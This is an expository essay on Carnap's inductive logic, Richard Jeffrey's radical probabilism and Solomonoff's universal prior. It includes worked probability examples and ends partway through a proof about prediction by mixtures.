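# Richard Jeffrey, Carnap's inductive logic and Solomonoff induction

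## Carnap's logical view of probability

Inductive logic is the study of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis that it does not prove. The German-born philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) worked on it from 1942 until his death. He held that this support is a logical relation between two statements, much like entailment, and that logic determines its strength or at least narrows it down. Richard Jeffrey and Ray Solomonoff developed parts of his work and reached very different conclusions. Jeffrey, Carnap's student and co-editor, came to think that probabilities are personal judgments and that nobody's starting probabilities are the correct ones. Solomonoff, an early researcher in artificial intelligence, used computer programs to define universal starting probabilities. Some theorists of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) use these as a model of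 ideal reasoning.

### Priors and the problem of induction

A *prior* is the probability someone assigns to a hypothesis H before taking evidence E into account. *Conditioning* is the standard way to update it. On learning E, the person replaces the probability of H with their old probability of H given E, which is the old probability of H and E together divided by the old probability of E.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* gives a simple example of conditioning. Three engines in a factory make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, of which 4, 2 and 4 per cent are faulty. For an item picked at random, the prior probabilities that it came from each engine are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. If the item is faulty, conditioning on this changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

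The factory's priors come from production figures. Someone who has seen a few white swans and wonders whether the next will be white has no such figures. Conditioning cannot provide a first prior, because it only turns one set of probabilities into another. Two people can condition correctly on the same evidence and still disagree badly because they started with different priors.

The background to this is the problem of induction, which philosophers usually trace to David Hume. No matter how many white swans a person has seen, the next could be black without contradiction. An argument that the future will resemble the past seems to assume that it will. Some philosophers tried to make the prediction follow deductively by adding a general principle, such as the uniformity of nature. Carnap (1945), in *On Inductive Logic*, agreed with what was by then the common opinion, that no such principle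 can turn induction into deduction. He wanted a theory of how far the observed cases support the prediction, and he accepted that a well-supported prediction can fail.

### Two concepts of probability

Carnap thought much of the dispute about probability arose because people used one word for two concepts. He had numbered the concepts in earlier work, but in *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, Carnap (1955) called them statistical and inductive probability.

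Statistical probability is relative frequency in the long run. If a physicist examines a new die, finds it perfectly regular and says that the probability of an ace is 1/6, the claim is about how the die would land in a long series of throws. It would hold even if somebody destroyed the die before the first throw.

Inductive probability, or logical probability, is the probability of a hypothesis relative to some evidence. If a hypothesis has probability 3/5 on certain evidence, anyone who has that evidence and no other relevant knowledge would be unreasonable to bet on the hypothesis at odds higher than 3 to 2.

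Carnap separated the two concepts with an example in which three observers consider the same die. The first knows only that it is a regular cube. The second also knows that it carries a heavy load on one side, but not which side. The third knows that the load favours the ace. The inductive probability of an ace is 1/6 for the first two observers and higher for the third. Since the die is the same for all three, these probabilities cannot describe the die. For the second observer, a probability of 1/6 for every face means only that the observer has no reason to favour one face over another in betting. It cannot be a forecast of frequencies, because the observer knows that the die is loaded.

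In *Inductive Logic and Science*, a 1951 talk, Carnap defended the claim that inductive probability belongs to logic. He argued that a statement such as "given certain weather observations, the probability of rain tomorrow is 1/5" describes a logical relation between the evidence and the hypothesis. All the facts about the weather are already in the evidence. Some critics had called the statement untestable and therefore meaningless, because nobody can observe rain of probability 1/5. Carnap replied that they had mistaken a logical statement for a factual one. Like an entailment, it is not tested by observing the weather. A probability close to 1 means that the hypothesis is nearly deducible from the evidence, and one close to 0 means that the two are nearly incompatible.

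This comparison with deduction also suggests how to put a number on the support that evidence gives a hypothesis. One statement entails another when the second is true in every possible case where the first is true. More generally, of all the cases where the evidence is true, we can measure the share where the hypothesis is true as well. Measuring this share requires weighting the cases, and choosing the weights turned out to be the hard part of Carnap's program.

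### Four individuals and one property

Carnap worked with very small formal languages. An example is a language with a single property B (say, "is black") and four individuals, such as balls from an urn. A *state-description* is a complete statement of which individuals have B and which lack it. Each ball is either black or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 state-descriptions. Grouped by the number of black balls, they fall into five patterns.

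| Pattern | State-descriptions in it | Weight of each, if all 16 are equal | Weight of each, if the 5 patterns are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 black | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 3 black | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 black | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 1 black | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 0 black | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

Choosing the sixteen weights fixes every other probability. The probability of a statement is the sum of the weights of the state-descriptions in which it is true, and a conditional probability is a ratio of two such sums.

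Someone who gives every state-description equal weight never learns anything from experience, although the choice seems fair because, before any experience, there seems to be no reason to think one state-description less probable than another. If the first three of four balls are black, two state-descriptions are left, one in which the fourth ball is black and one in which it is not. Each has weight 1/16, so the probability that the fourth ball is black is (1/16)/(2/16) = 1/2. It was 1/2 before anyone drew a ball, and it would be 1/2 after any other result of the first three draws. Carnap calculated that even after a hundred individuals, all with the property, the probability that the next one has it is still 1/2. He nevertheless counted Charles Sanders Peirce and Ludwig Wittgenstein among the method's supporters, as well as John Maynard Keynes in one chapter of his book on probability.

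### Regularity and symmetry

If equal weights are wrong, we need another constraint to choose the right ones. Carnap first required *regularity*, meaning that every state-description has a weight greater than zero. The weights represent the position before any evidence, when nobody has grounds for excluding a logical possibility. A zero weight would also be permanent, because conditioning on evidence cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. Someone who gave zero to "three black, then one white" would be certain, after seeing three black balls, that the fourth would be black.

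The second requirement is *symmetry*, now better known as exchangeability. Probabilities must not change when individuals swap places. In the example, the four state-descriptions with exactly one white ball must have equal weights, because they differ only in which ball is white. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* quotes Carnap's argument for this from *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), his main book on the subject. Suppose the evidence is that balls a and b are black, and compare the prediction that c is black with the prediction that d is black. Balls c and d may differ in many ways, but the evidence contains nothing about either. It therefore has the same logical relation to both predictions and should support them to the same degree. Deductive logic also treats individuals alike, since an inference that is valid for c is valid for d.

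Carnap added that writers on probability had relied on symmetry without stating it. They ask for the probability that the next object has a property, given how many objects were observed and how many of them had it, but not which ones. But the British philosopher W. E. Johnson had stated the condition in 1924, and Carnap had read the passage, taken notes on it, and then evidently forgotten it. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti also studied the condition, though he treated it as an assumption a person might make about particular data, whereas Carnap considered it a demand of rationality.

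The argument for symmetry is probably the best in Carnap's system, because it assumes only that a name by itself is not evidence. But symmetry alone achieves little. Equal weights on all sixteen state-descriptions are both regular and symmetrical, yet they prevent learning. With an unlimited supply of individuals, regularity and symmetry together guarantee that seeing a black ball never makes the next one less likely to be black, but they do not guarantee that it makes the next one more likely.

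### The function c*

Symmetry reduces the sixteen unknown weights to five, one for each pattern. In 1945 Carnap proposed making those five equal, an idea he developed in the 1950 book. Each pattern receives 1/5, which its state-descriptions share equally, as in the last column of the table. He called the resulting measure of support *c\**.

Let the first three balls be black again. The state-description with four black balls has weight 1/5, and the one with a white fourth ball has weight 1/20. The probability that the fourth ball is black is therefore

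(1/5) / (1/5 + 1/20) = 4/5.

The same calculation gives a probability of 1/2 that the next ball is black before any draw, 2/3 after one black ball and 3/4 after two. If the second of the three balls had been white, the probability that the fourth is black would be 3/5. Once balls have been drawn, the probability moves from 1/2 towards the observed frequency of black balls but does not reach it.

The learning comes from c* giving the patterns equal weight. Only one state-description makes all the balls black, while six make two of them black, so the uniform one starts with six times the weight of each of those six. Carnap thus put a preference for uniform cases into the definition of support, whereas older philosophers had put the uniformity of nature into induction as a claim about the world. Anyone who doubts the old principle can still ask why the patterns should have equal weights. Carnap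 thought that there were "good and even compelling reasons" for treating individuals symmetrically, since they are alike as far as logic goes. He did not claim the same for patterns, which differ logically because one may contain a single state-description and another six. The only justification he offered for c* was its consequences.

Some of those consequences are impressive. Scientists generally think that varied evidence counts for more than repetitive evidence, but the American philosopher Ernest Nagel had doubted that any numerical measure of support could reflect this. Carnap applied c* to Nagel's own example, with some assumptions about the form of the law. A hundred favourable tests, divided equally between two kinds of specimen, gave the law a value more than four times as high as 200 tests divided 198 to 2, even though c* is not defined in terms of variety. But c* also gives any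 universal law a probability of zero when the number of individuals is infinite. Carnap accepted this result and tried to make it harmless.

He also had to restrict the old "principle of indifference", the rule that possibilities are equally probable when nothing favours one of them, because applying it freely produces contradictions. If the balls in an urn may be blue, red or yellow, applying the rule to "blue or not blue" gives 1/2 for blue and 1/4 for red, while applying it to "red or not red" gives the reverse. Carnap avoided this by fixing one division into properties in advance, but this made the results depend on the language chosen.

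### From one function to a family

Carnap never said that c* was the only acceptable measure, or even the best possible one. Two years after the book, in *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), he placed it in an infinite family. For an individual not yet observed, the probability that it has property i is

(nᵢ + λ/k) / (n + λ).

Here n is the number of individuals observed so far, and nᵢ is the number of those that had property i. The number of properties in the division is k, which is 2 in the example (black and not black). The user chooses λ (lambda), a number from zero to infinity.

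The formula is a weighted average of the observed frequency, nᵢ/n, and the starting value, 1/k. A larger λ keeps the result near the starting value for longer. One can think of λ as the number of imaginary observations, spread evenly over the k properties, that the user adds to the real ones. Setting λ equal to k, which is 2 in the example, gives c*.

| λ | Fourth ball black, after three black | Fourth ball black, after black, white, black |
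|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 7/8 | 5/8 |
| 2 (c*) | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| 10 | 8/13 | 7/13 |
| infinity | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both extreme values of λ are unsatisfactory. When λ is infinite, the formula weights all state-descriptions equally, and no amount of evidence changes the prediction. When λ is zero, the prediction equals the observed frequency, so after three black balls a fourth black ball is certain, a result Carnap had already called "hardly acceptable". Setting λ to zero also violates regularity, because it gives "three black, then one white" a probability of zero. Every value in between allows learning, but the formula itself provides no reason to prefer one to another.

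Carnap spent much of his remaining career looking for further constraints that might narrow the choice. In *Explication of Inductive Probability*, Maher (2010) thinks critics have concentrated too much on Carnap's early work. He sets out the system Carnap was working on when he died, which Jeffrey later edited. It keeps regularity and symmetry and adds two axioms. The first, instantial relevance, requires that finding a property in one individual raises the probability of finding it in another. Weighting state-descriptions equally violates this axiom. The second, the λ-condition, makes the probability of a property depend only on how many individuals have been observed and how many of them had it.

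For a division into more than two properties, these axioms lead to a formula like that of 1952, except that each property has its own starting value, γ (gamma), in place of 1/k. Carnap proposed to measure γ by the share of the relevant space of qualities that the property covers. If red covers a twentieth of the space of colours, then before any observation the probability that an object is red is 1/20, however many other colours the language has names for. He compared the effects of λ in many examples, concluded that it should not be much below 1 or much above 2, and recommended using either 1 or 2. He chose these values because their results looked reasonable and did not derive them from the axioms.

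The λ-condition ignores similarities between properties, a weakness that does not show in a language with only one property. An orange object seems to be better evidence that another object is red than a blue object is, but under the λ-condition both count equally, since neither is red. Maher notes that Carnap knew this and kept the condition only for cases in which such similarities do not matter. In the last part of his system, published in 1980, Carnap added parameters for the similarity between properties, so that evidence about one property could count more towards similar ones.

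Over thirty years, Carnap thus moved from one function to an ever larger class of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a step toward the view that every coherent set of probabilities is acceptable. Carnap did not go that far. He always required symmetry, though eventually only of the initial function and not of a person's present opinions.

### What Carnap thought could be justified

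Carnap distinguished two demands in requests for a justification of inductive logic. The first is that the system should agree with how people reason inductively in science and daily life, wherever that reasoning is definite enough to compare. Carnap believed that c* met this demand. He likened such a system to Euclid's geometry, which put the spatial beliefs of surveyors and builders into exact form long before Gauss asked whether it was true of physical space. The second demand is to show that this reasoning is valid. An exact system does not show that, he said, although without one it is unclear what needs justifying.

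On the second demand, Carnap credited Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who had defended predicting by observed frequency. Reichenbach showed that this rule approaches the true relative frequency of a property in the long run. Carnap agreed, but pointed out that infinitely many other rules do so too, including those given by every finite value of λ. Convergence therefore cannot help anyone decide between 1, 4/5 and 8/13 after three black balls. At the time, Carnap hoped to compare rules by their total winnings over a comprehensive system of bets. By 1950 he had seen that such a comparison could never be decisive, because for any two methods, the first does better in some state-descriptions. In the example, a person with a low λ does best on the fourth ball if it is black and worst if it is white.

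Carnap's comments on how to choose a method then changed more than once. In 1952 he compared an inductive method to a saw or an automobile, which people replace when they find a better one. He later moved away from this view and gave more weight to reasons of principle. In 1957 he wrote that a proof that induction must succeed is "neither possible nor needed". He still wanted a "vindication", which means showing that one method has better prospects than another of reaching a given goal.

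In his last essays, Carnap looked for such reasons in decision theory. To defend an axiom, he tried to show that someone who broke it would, in some possible situation, act unreasonably. The clearest example is regularity, since a person who breaks it by giving zero probability to "three black, then one white" should be willing to accept a bet that loses money if that happens and pays nothing otherwise. Carnap acknowledged that reasons of this kind are not purely logical. His position is consistent, but it gives logic a smaller role than the phrase "logical probability" suggests. A statement such as "the probability is 4/5" is a matter of calculation only after someone has chosen the probability function, and that choice is a question about rational action.

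Recent scholars have emphasized this practical side. Groves (2015), in *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, argues that tolerance was basic to the whole program, so that Carnap always saw adopting a system as a practical decision, never as a search for true axioms. French (2015), in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, likens Carnap to an engineer who wants a design that is good enough, and quotes a 1966 remark: "We can never claim that our method is perfect." Both are right that Carnap did not claim to have found the one correct function, but they make him sound more relaxed than he was. In 1955 he said that authors who weighted all state-descriptions equally had chosen "the wrong method", which suggests that he did not see the choice as a mere matter of taste. In one of his last essays he wrote that infinitely many functions were still acceptable, that further axioms would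 presumably narrow them down, and that nobody yet knew whether the process would end with a single function.

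## Jeffrey's collaboration with Carnap and his turn to personal probability

Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002) edited Carnap's last work on inductive logic, although by then he no longer believed that logic could determine which probabilities a person should start from. He discovered Carnap's writings as an undergraduate in Boston, spent two years in the US Navy, and then studied with Carnap at the University of Chicago, where he earned an MA in 1952. In *Richard Jeffrey, Curriculum Vitae*, he wrote that "teenage logical positivism" had led him there. He also traced both his view of probability and the later collaboration to his studies with Carnap and with Carl Gustav Hempel, the philosopher of science who supervised his doctorate.

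### The thesis and the two volumes

Jeffrey designed computers at MIT for some years before he went to Princeton in 1955. His PhD thesis, *Contributions to the Theory of Inductive Probability* (1957), dealt with Carnap's subject, and he and Carnap exchanged letters about it. The letters, in the Pittsburgh archive folder *Copies of Correspondence with Carnap regarding Jeffrey's PhD Thesis* (1957), run from June 1957 to January 1958 and include one page from Carnap in July and four pages from Jeffrey in November.

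Carnap had meant to write a second volume of *Logical Foundations of Probability* but never did. In 1960 he planned to replace it with a collection of articles, *Studies in Inductive Logic and Probability* (1971), and Jeffrey became his co-editor. Drafts of the opening article, *The Aim of Inductive Logic*, date from 1961 to 1966. Carnap later enlarged it under the title "Inductive Logic and Rational Decisions". He and Jeffrey were still corresponding about the first volume of *Studies* in 1969 and 1970, and Carnap died the year before it came out.

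Besides that essay, Carnap and Jeffrey's *Studies in Inductive Logic and Probability, Volume I* contains the first part of Carnap's "Basic System", in which he assigned probabilities to events, as mathematicians do, and no longer to sentences. Jeffrey wrote the editorial introduction and a long article on the mathematics behind modern probability, measure theory, which Carnap had not used in 1950. Two articles, by Jürgen Humburg and Haim Gaifman, deal with learning from instances.

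Jeffrey alone edited the second volume, which appeared in 1980 and contains the rest of Carnap's system. Jaakko Hintikka and Ilkka Niiniluoto contributed a system in which universal laws can have a probability above zero even when there are infinitely many individuals, which c* does not allow. In another article, a well-known statement of the alternative to Carnap's view, the American philosopher David Lewis kept Carnap's idea that there are two concepts of probability but replaced both concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis replaced degree of confirmation with degree of belief.

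### De Finetti's theorem

Humburg and Gaifman proved that symmetry already implies most of instantial relevance, the axiom that drawing one black ball makes another more likely. They used a theorem of de Finetti's from the 1930s.

The theorem concerns an endless series of draws, each black or not black. Suppose a person's probabilities for these draws are symmetrical, so that the order of the results makes no difference. De Finetti proved that this person's probabilities match those of someone who thinks the results come from tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and who gives certain weights to the possible biases. The person need not believe in any such coin, because the weights only restate the opinions they already have.

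Suppose someone gives half the weight to a bias of 0.2 towards black and half to a bias of 0.8. The probability that the first ball is black is then 0.5. If it is black, conditioning changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, because a black ball was four times as likely under the second bias. The probability that the next ball is black is now 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. In general, one black ball changes the probability of black from the average bias to the average of the squared bias divided by the average bias. Because a variance is never negative, this change is never a decrease, and it is an increase whenever the person gives weight to more than one bias.

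Giving equal weight to all state-descriptions amounts to being certain that the coin is fair, so anyone who does this cannot learn. Spreading the weight evenly over all biases gives c*. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983), Jeffrey noted that with this even spread, the probability of heads on all of the first n tosses is 1/(n + 1). For four black balls that is 1/5, the weight c* gives them. The theorem requires an endless series. If an urn holds exactly two black balls and two white ones, a person's probabilities for the four draws can still be symmetrical, but each black ball drawn makes the next less likely to be black.

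Carnap needed reason to require symmetry, because he wanted inductive logic to explain why people should learn from experience. De Finetti's theorem explains this for anyone who happens to have a symmetrical opinion about a series of events. Fitelson (2005), in a review of Jeffrey's last book, calls the theorem a key to how personal probabilities can respond to statistics without being capricious. If two people have symmetrical opinions and neither rules out any range of biases, their predictions will come close together after enough draws, however differently they weighted the possible biases at the start. Someone who expects a trend, or who thinks that rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely, does not have a symmetrical opinion but breaks no law of logic. Jeffrey could therefore keep the mathematics of symmetry and give up Carnap's claim that reason requires it.

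### Probabilities as judgments

Jeffrey still required a person's probabilities to be coherent, and in *Subjective Probability* (Jeffrey, 2004) he explained the requirement through the prices people would pay for tickets. Suppose that exactly three of the candidates in an election are sages. A ticket that pays $1 if any sage wins is worth the same as a set of three tickets, one for each sage, that each pay $1 if that sage wins. Someone who prices the single ticket differently from the set is valuing the same payoff in two ways, and a trader can take their money whoever wins.

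Coherence makes probabilities fit together but does not provide the initial ones. One traditional way to get them is to divide the possibilities into equally probable cases. If an ordinary coin is tossed twice, the probability of two heads is 1/3 if the cases are the possible numbers of heads (two, one or none), and 1/4 if they are the four possible sequences. These two divisions correspond to Carnap's patterns and state-descriptions. Jeffrey remarked that the finer division makes more sense here, but that cases can always be divided further, for instance by whether a head faces north. He argued that some divisions seem more natural than others because people already have opinions about which cases are equally probable.

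The other traditional source of probabilities is observed frequency, which Jeffrey challenged with an invented word, "goy". A goy is a girl born before the 22nd century or a boy born later. About 49 per cent of recorded births have been girls. Every girl so far has been a goy, and no boy has, so about 49 per cent of births have also been goys. Reading probabilities straight from these figures gives a 49 per cent chance that the first child of the 22nd century will be a girl and a 49 per cent chance that it will be a goy, which by then means a boy. The two should add up to 100 per cent. Jeffrey pointed out that choosing which statistic to use is a matter of judgment, even though everyone can see the right choice.

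Carnap could have accepted much of this, but he hoped that further axioms would narrow the choice of starting probabilities. Jeffrey saw no reason to wait for such axioms. He also did not expect people to have an exact probability for everything. Someone who gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.8 is committed only to a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 that both are true. Jeffrey therefore represented a person's state of belief by the set of all probability functions that fit their judgments.

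### Learning without certainty

In Carnap's system, a rational degree of belief depends on an initial function and a statement of all the evidence. Jeffrey came to doubt the second as well as the first. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis had written that "if anything is to be probable, then something must be certain", and conditioning fits that maxim because anyone who conditions on E gives E a probability of 1 from then on. According to Joyce's biographical entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, Jeffrey often quoted the line to reject it.

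His best example, which he took from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, is a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. A listener knows that the reader is one of two actors, Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and thinks them about equally likely. Once the recording starts, the listener becomes about 90 per cent sure that it is Gielgud. Something definite in the sound caused the change, but the listener has nothing to condition on, because they could not put it into a sentence or recognize that sentence if somebody else wrote it. People recognize friends' faces and familiar foods in the same way, and Jeffrey saw nothing irrational in it.

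He called his rule for such cases *probability kinematics*, and most philosophers now call it Jeffrey conditioning. Let P be the old probabilities and Q the new ones. Suppose that experience changes the probability of E without changing how E bears on A, so that

Q(A|E) = P(A|E) and Q(A|not-E) = P(A|not-E).

Jeffrey called this condition rigidity. Since A can be true either together with E or without it, coherence requires that

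Q(A) = Q(E)Q(A|E) + Q(not-E)Q(A|not-E).

Replacing the new conditional probabilities with the old ones gives the rule:

Q(A) = Q(E)P(A|E) + Q(not-E)P(A|not-E).

Let E be the hypothesis that the reader is Olivier and A the hypothesis that the reader loved the actress Vivien Leigh. Suppose that P(A|E) = 0.9 and P(A|not-E) = 0.2, and that the voice makes the listener 80 per cent sure of Olivier. Then

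Q(A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76.

The probability of A had been 0.55 when the two actors were equally likely. If the listener were certain it was Olivier, the rule would give 0.9, the same as ordinary conditioning. If the listener were 90 per cent sure it was Gielgud, as in Jeffrey's story, the rule would give 0.27.

Jeffrey did not think his rule was always right. It follows from coherence when rigidity holds but has no justification otherwise. If the reader sighed at Leigh's name, the recording would be evidence about A in its own right, and the listener would have to reconsider the 0.9 and the 0.2.

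Critics objected that the order of experiences can change the final probability. If one look at a cloth makes a person 80 per cent sure that it is green and a second look makes them 30 per cent sure, they end at 30 per cent, but in the reverse order they end at 80 per cent. Joyce answers that the order should matter when each experience overrides the previous opinion. When each experience instead multiplies the odds, say by four and then by a half, the order makes no difference.

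Jeffrey's rule does not explain where the 0.8 comes from. It spreads a change of opinion through a person's other beliefs in the same way whether the change comes from a trained ear or from wishful thinking. Jeffrey accepted this. He called his position *radical probabilism*, the view that "all knowledge might be merely probable", with no foundation of certain evidence. The guide to the University of Pittsburgh's *Richard C. Jeffrey Papers* adds that he gave up trying to divide judgment into a rational part and an empirical part, the division Carnap's system depends on.

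### Credence and credibility

Carnap knew that personalists regarded symmetry as optional, and in his late essays he answered by distinguishing credence from credibility. A person's *credence* is their degree of belief at a given time. Their *credibility* function gives the degree of belief they would have in any hypothesis if a given statement were all their evidence. Carnap thought that to judge whether someone is rational, we need to know how they would respond to different evidence, not just what they believe at one moment. He imagined building a robot and asked which initial functions would be reasonable to give it.

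Carnap held that symmetry applies only to the initial function. Someone should treat balls c and d alike unless they know that c came from a mostly black shipment and d from a mostly white one. He also limited the requirement to individuals whose names have "the same logical nature", which excludes names that mark positions in an order.

This is a good reply to the objection that reasonable people often have opinions that are not symmetrical, but it is much weaker against Jeffrey. Nobody has ever been in the initial state, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats talk of it as a device for teaching the logic. Working back from a person's present opinions to an initial function also requires a statement of all their evidence, which the listener to the recording cannot give.

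Even with such a statement, symmetry rules out very little. Suppose a person thinks that ball a is almost certainly black and ball b almost certainly white, and knows only that a is scratched and b is smooth. A symmetrical initial function can lead to this opinion, as long as it would have led to the reverse opinion if b had been scratched and a smooth. The same method works for any coherent opinion about any number of balls if the evidence describes each ball differently. Symmetry therefore limits how a person's opinions may vary with the evidence, but hardly limits their current opinions. Carnap's reply works best for his robot, which has a first state and could receive its evidence in sentences.

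### Whether personalism lets anything pass

Jeffrey argued that people cannot adopt opinions at will, even if coherence is the only requirement. They mostly judge as they do "because it would be unthinkable not to". He compared the worry that people would believe whatever they like to supposing that people will wear anything when there are no laws about dress. It is legal to wear chain mail on a city bus, but few people do.

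He also showed that coherence, combined with some modest judgments, can determine a person's probabilities without an axiom about frequencies. Suppose a doctor has a hundred patients and no reason to think any one of them more likely to be ill than another. The probabilities of illness must add up to the number of patients the doctor expects to be ill. If the doctor learns only that exactly 30 are ill, each probability must be 0.3.

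These answers explain why personalists need not expect chaos, but not what is wrong with the rare person who does wear the chain mail. Someone who was certain from the start that every ball is white except the next one could be coherent. Jeffrey left it to the people conducting an inquiry to judge what is reasonable. They may dismiss what none of them is inclined to believe, but where they really disagree, they must treat both sides as reasonable. That describes scientific argument fairly well, but it gives an outsider no independent standard for saying that the whole group is wrong.

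His defenders have tried to strengthen the position. In *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2006), Lyle Zynda defended Jeffrey against the charge that he could not consistently call probabilities subjective and still consider some judgments better than others. Skyrms, in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (2006), extended coherence to changes of opinion over time. On this approach, a person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have tomorrow, weighted by how likely they think each one is, so nobody can coherently plan to become more confident whatever happens. This constrains changes of opinion without requiring evidence to be certain, but the person who was sure about the white balls can satisfy it too.

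### How far Carnap moved

Carnap's late vocabulary of credences, bets and decisions sounds much like Jeffrey's, so some readers conclude that Carnap changed his mind about probability. In his later years he "more-or-less adopts the subjectivist interpretation", according to a University of Washington lecture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sandy Zabell sees two different Carnaps, while Marta Sznajder thinks the change was mainly one of terminology. In *What Is Probability*, Sznajder (2018) also argues that the labels "logical" and "subjective" are too vague to classify his position. Carnap insisted that his basic view of probability had stayed the same.

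Sznajder's reading fits the evidence better. To the end, Carnap required every initial function to be symmetric. He also kept looking for axioms that would exclude more of these functions, which a personalist would have no reason to do.

In *Carnap's Voluntarism* (1994), Jeffrey emphasized Carnap's belief that people have to choose their concepts and methods, because neither the world nor reason chooses for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap* adopts Jeffrey's term "voluntarism" for this attitude and finds it throughout Carnap's philosophy. French's *Explicating Formal Epistemology* (2015), which follows Jeffrey's development, presents his radical probabilism as another way of carrying out Carnap's own project of replacing vague ideas about rational belief with exact ones. Galavotti's *Probabilism and Beyond* (1996) instead traces the roots of radical probabilism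 to de Finetti and the British philosopher Frank Ramsey.

Galavotti is right about Jeffrey's doctrines. He took his treatment of symmetry from de Finetti, and he quoted Ramsey on the problem of half-certain perceptions, which Jeffrey's own updating rule was meant to solve. He resembled Carnap more in his way of working than in his doctrines. In *After Carnap*, Jeffrey (1991) praised his teacher for caring more about solving problems than defending doctrines, and for welcoming progress no matter who made it.

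## Solomonoff's universal prior and its debt to Carnap

Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), who studied physics at Chicago from 1946, also took Carnap's courses there. According to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), he had started on his main problem, finding a general method of discovering scientific truths, when he was about 16, and he already thought then that probability had something to do with it. Carnap gave him a precise way to state the problem.

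### What Solomonoff took from Carnap

In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Solomonoff asked how probable each continuation of a long sequence of symbols is, given the sequence so far. He wrote that, "in the language of Carnap", he wanted c(a, T), the degree to which the known sequence T supports the continuation a. In *Universal Prediction* (2018), Sterkenburg points out further parallels. Carnap had treated predictions about particular cases as the most important kind of induction and said that people can make them without first formulating laws. Solomonoff likewise wanted to go straight from past data to future events.

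In a 1997 memoir, which Sterkenburg quotes, Solomonoff said that he had liked this directness and the idea of representing the universe as a string of symbols. But Carnap's way of choosing the prior "seemed unreasonable" to him, because it depended on the language and the data had less effect on the predictions as the language became richer. The function c* does behave like this. With one property, three black balls raise the probability that a fourth will be black from 1/2 to 4/5. If the language has nine more yes-or-no properties, there are 1,024 possible kinds of ball, half of them black, and three black balls raise the probability only to (3 + 512)/(3 + 1,024), or about 0.501.

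Solomonoff found his replacement for Carnap's method outside philosophy. Claude Shannon's information theory connected the amount of information in a message with its probability, which led Solomonoff to ask how few binary digits could store a given body of data. In the 1950s Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of artificial intelligence, introduced him to Turing machines, the mathematical model of a computer. He also read the linguist Noam Chomsky on formal grammars. Grace Solomonoff writes in *Events Foreseen* (2020) that he saw these grammars as a basis for "solving Carnap's problem".

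Carnap was Solomonoff's precursor in the problem he addressed and in the form of his solution, which is to assign probabilities to whole sequences in advance and then condition on the data. He did not anticipate Solomonoff's probabilities themselves, because his system has nothing like a computer program in it. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, note that Solomonoff's first report on the theory, from 1960, cites only Carnap's 1950 book. They say Solomonoff wanted a general theory that would overcome the book's shortcomings. In *Notes on Scientific Method*, Solomonoff called his own method "essentially that of Rudolf Carnap", with a more complex probability function.

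The influence seems to have gone only from Carnap to Solomonoff. Sterkenburg found four pages of notes on Solomonoff in Carnap's archive, dated March 1951 and containing calculations with Shannon's measure of information, but no evidence that Carnap read Solomonoff's later work. He adds that Solomonoff simplified Carnap's approach. Carnap considered choosing a suitable language a large part of the task, whereas Solomonoff began with data already expressed in symbols.

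### From programs to predictions

The *Solomonoff prior* of a sequence x, written M(x), is the probability that a universal computer's output begins with x when a fair coin toss decides each digit of its input. The computer reads its input from a tape of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and occasionally writes a 0 or a 1 that it cannot erase. It is universal in the sense that, with the right instructions at the start of the tape, it can imitate any other computer.

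A program for x is a string of digits that makes the computer write x, perhaps with more after it, and that has no unnecessary digits at the end. The coin produces any particular string of n digits with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a program of 10 digits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 digits has a weight of about one in a million. Adding these weights gives

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p for x.

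Prediction is ordinary conditioning. After x, the probability that y comes next is M(xy)/M(x). Suppose that only three programs produced 0101, with lengths of 3, 5 and 6 digits, and that the first and third would write 0 next while the second would write 1. Then M(0101) would be 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/64 = 11/64, and the probability of another 0 would be (9/64)/(11/64) = 9/11. (A real universal computer has infinitely many programs for every sequence.)

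In his 1960 report, Solomonoff first used only the shortest program, then suggested that every description of a sequence should have some weight. He gave equal weight to programs of the same length, whereas Carnap had given equal weight to patterns of outcomes. Li (2014), in *Why Inductive Logic Needs Solomonoff Prior?*, describes Solomonoff's choice as indifference between causes of the phenomena.

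There is a second way to write the prior, which the Russian mathematician Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970. Take a list of predictors, each of which assigns a probability μᵢ(x) to every sequence x. Give each a positive weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. Their mixture is

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

Conditioning the mixture on a new outcome multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability it assigned to that outcome and then rescales the weights, so predictors that do badly lose influence.

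Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that a mixture never does much worse than any predictor in it. The proof measures error by log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability given to what actually happened. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two bits, and a correct prediction made with certainty costs nothing. Because successive probabilities multiply, the total loss on a sequence x is −log₂ of the probability given to the whole of x. The mixture gives x a probability of at least wᵢμᵢ(x), since the other terms in the sum cannot be negative. Taking logarithms,

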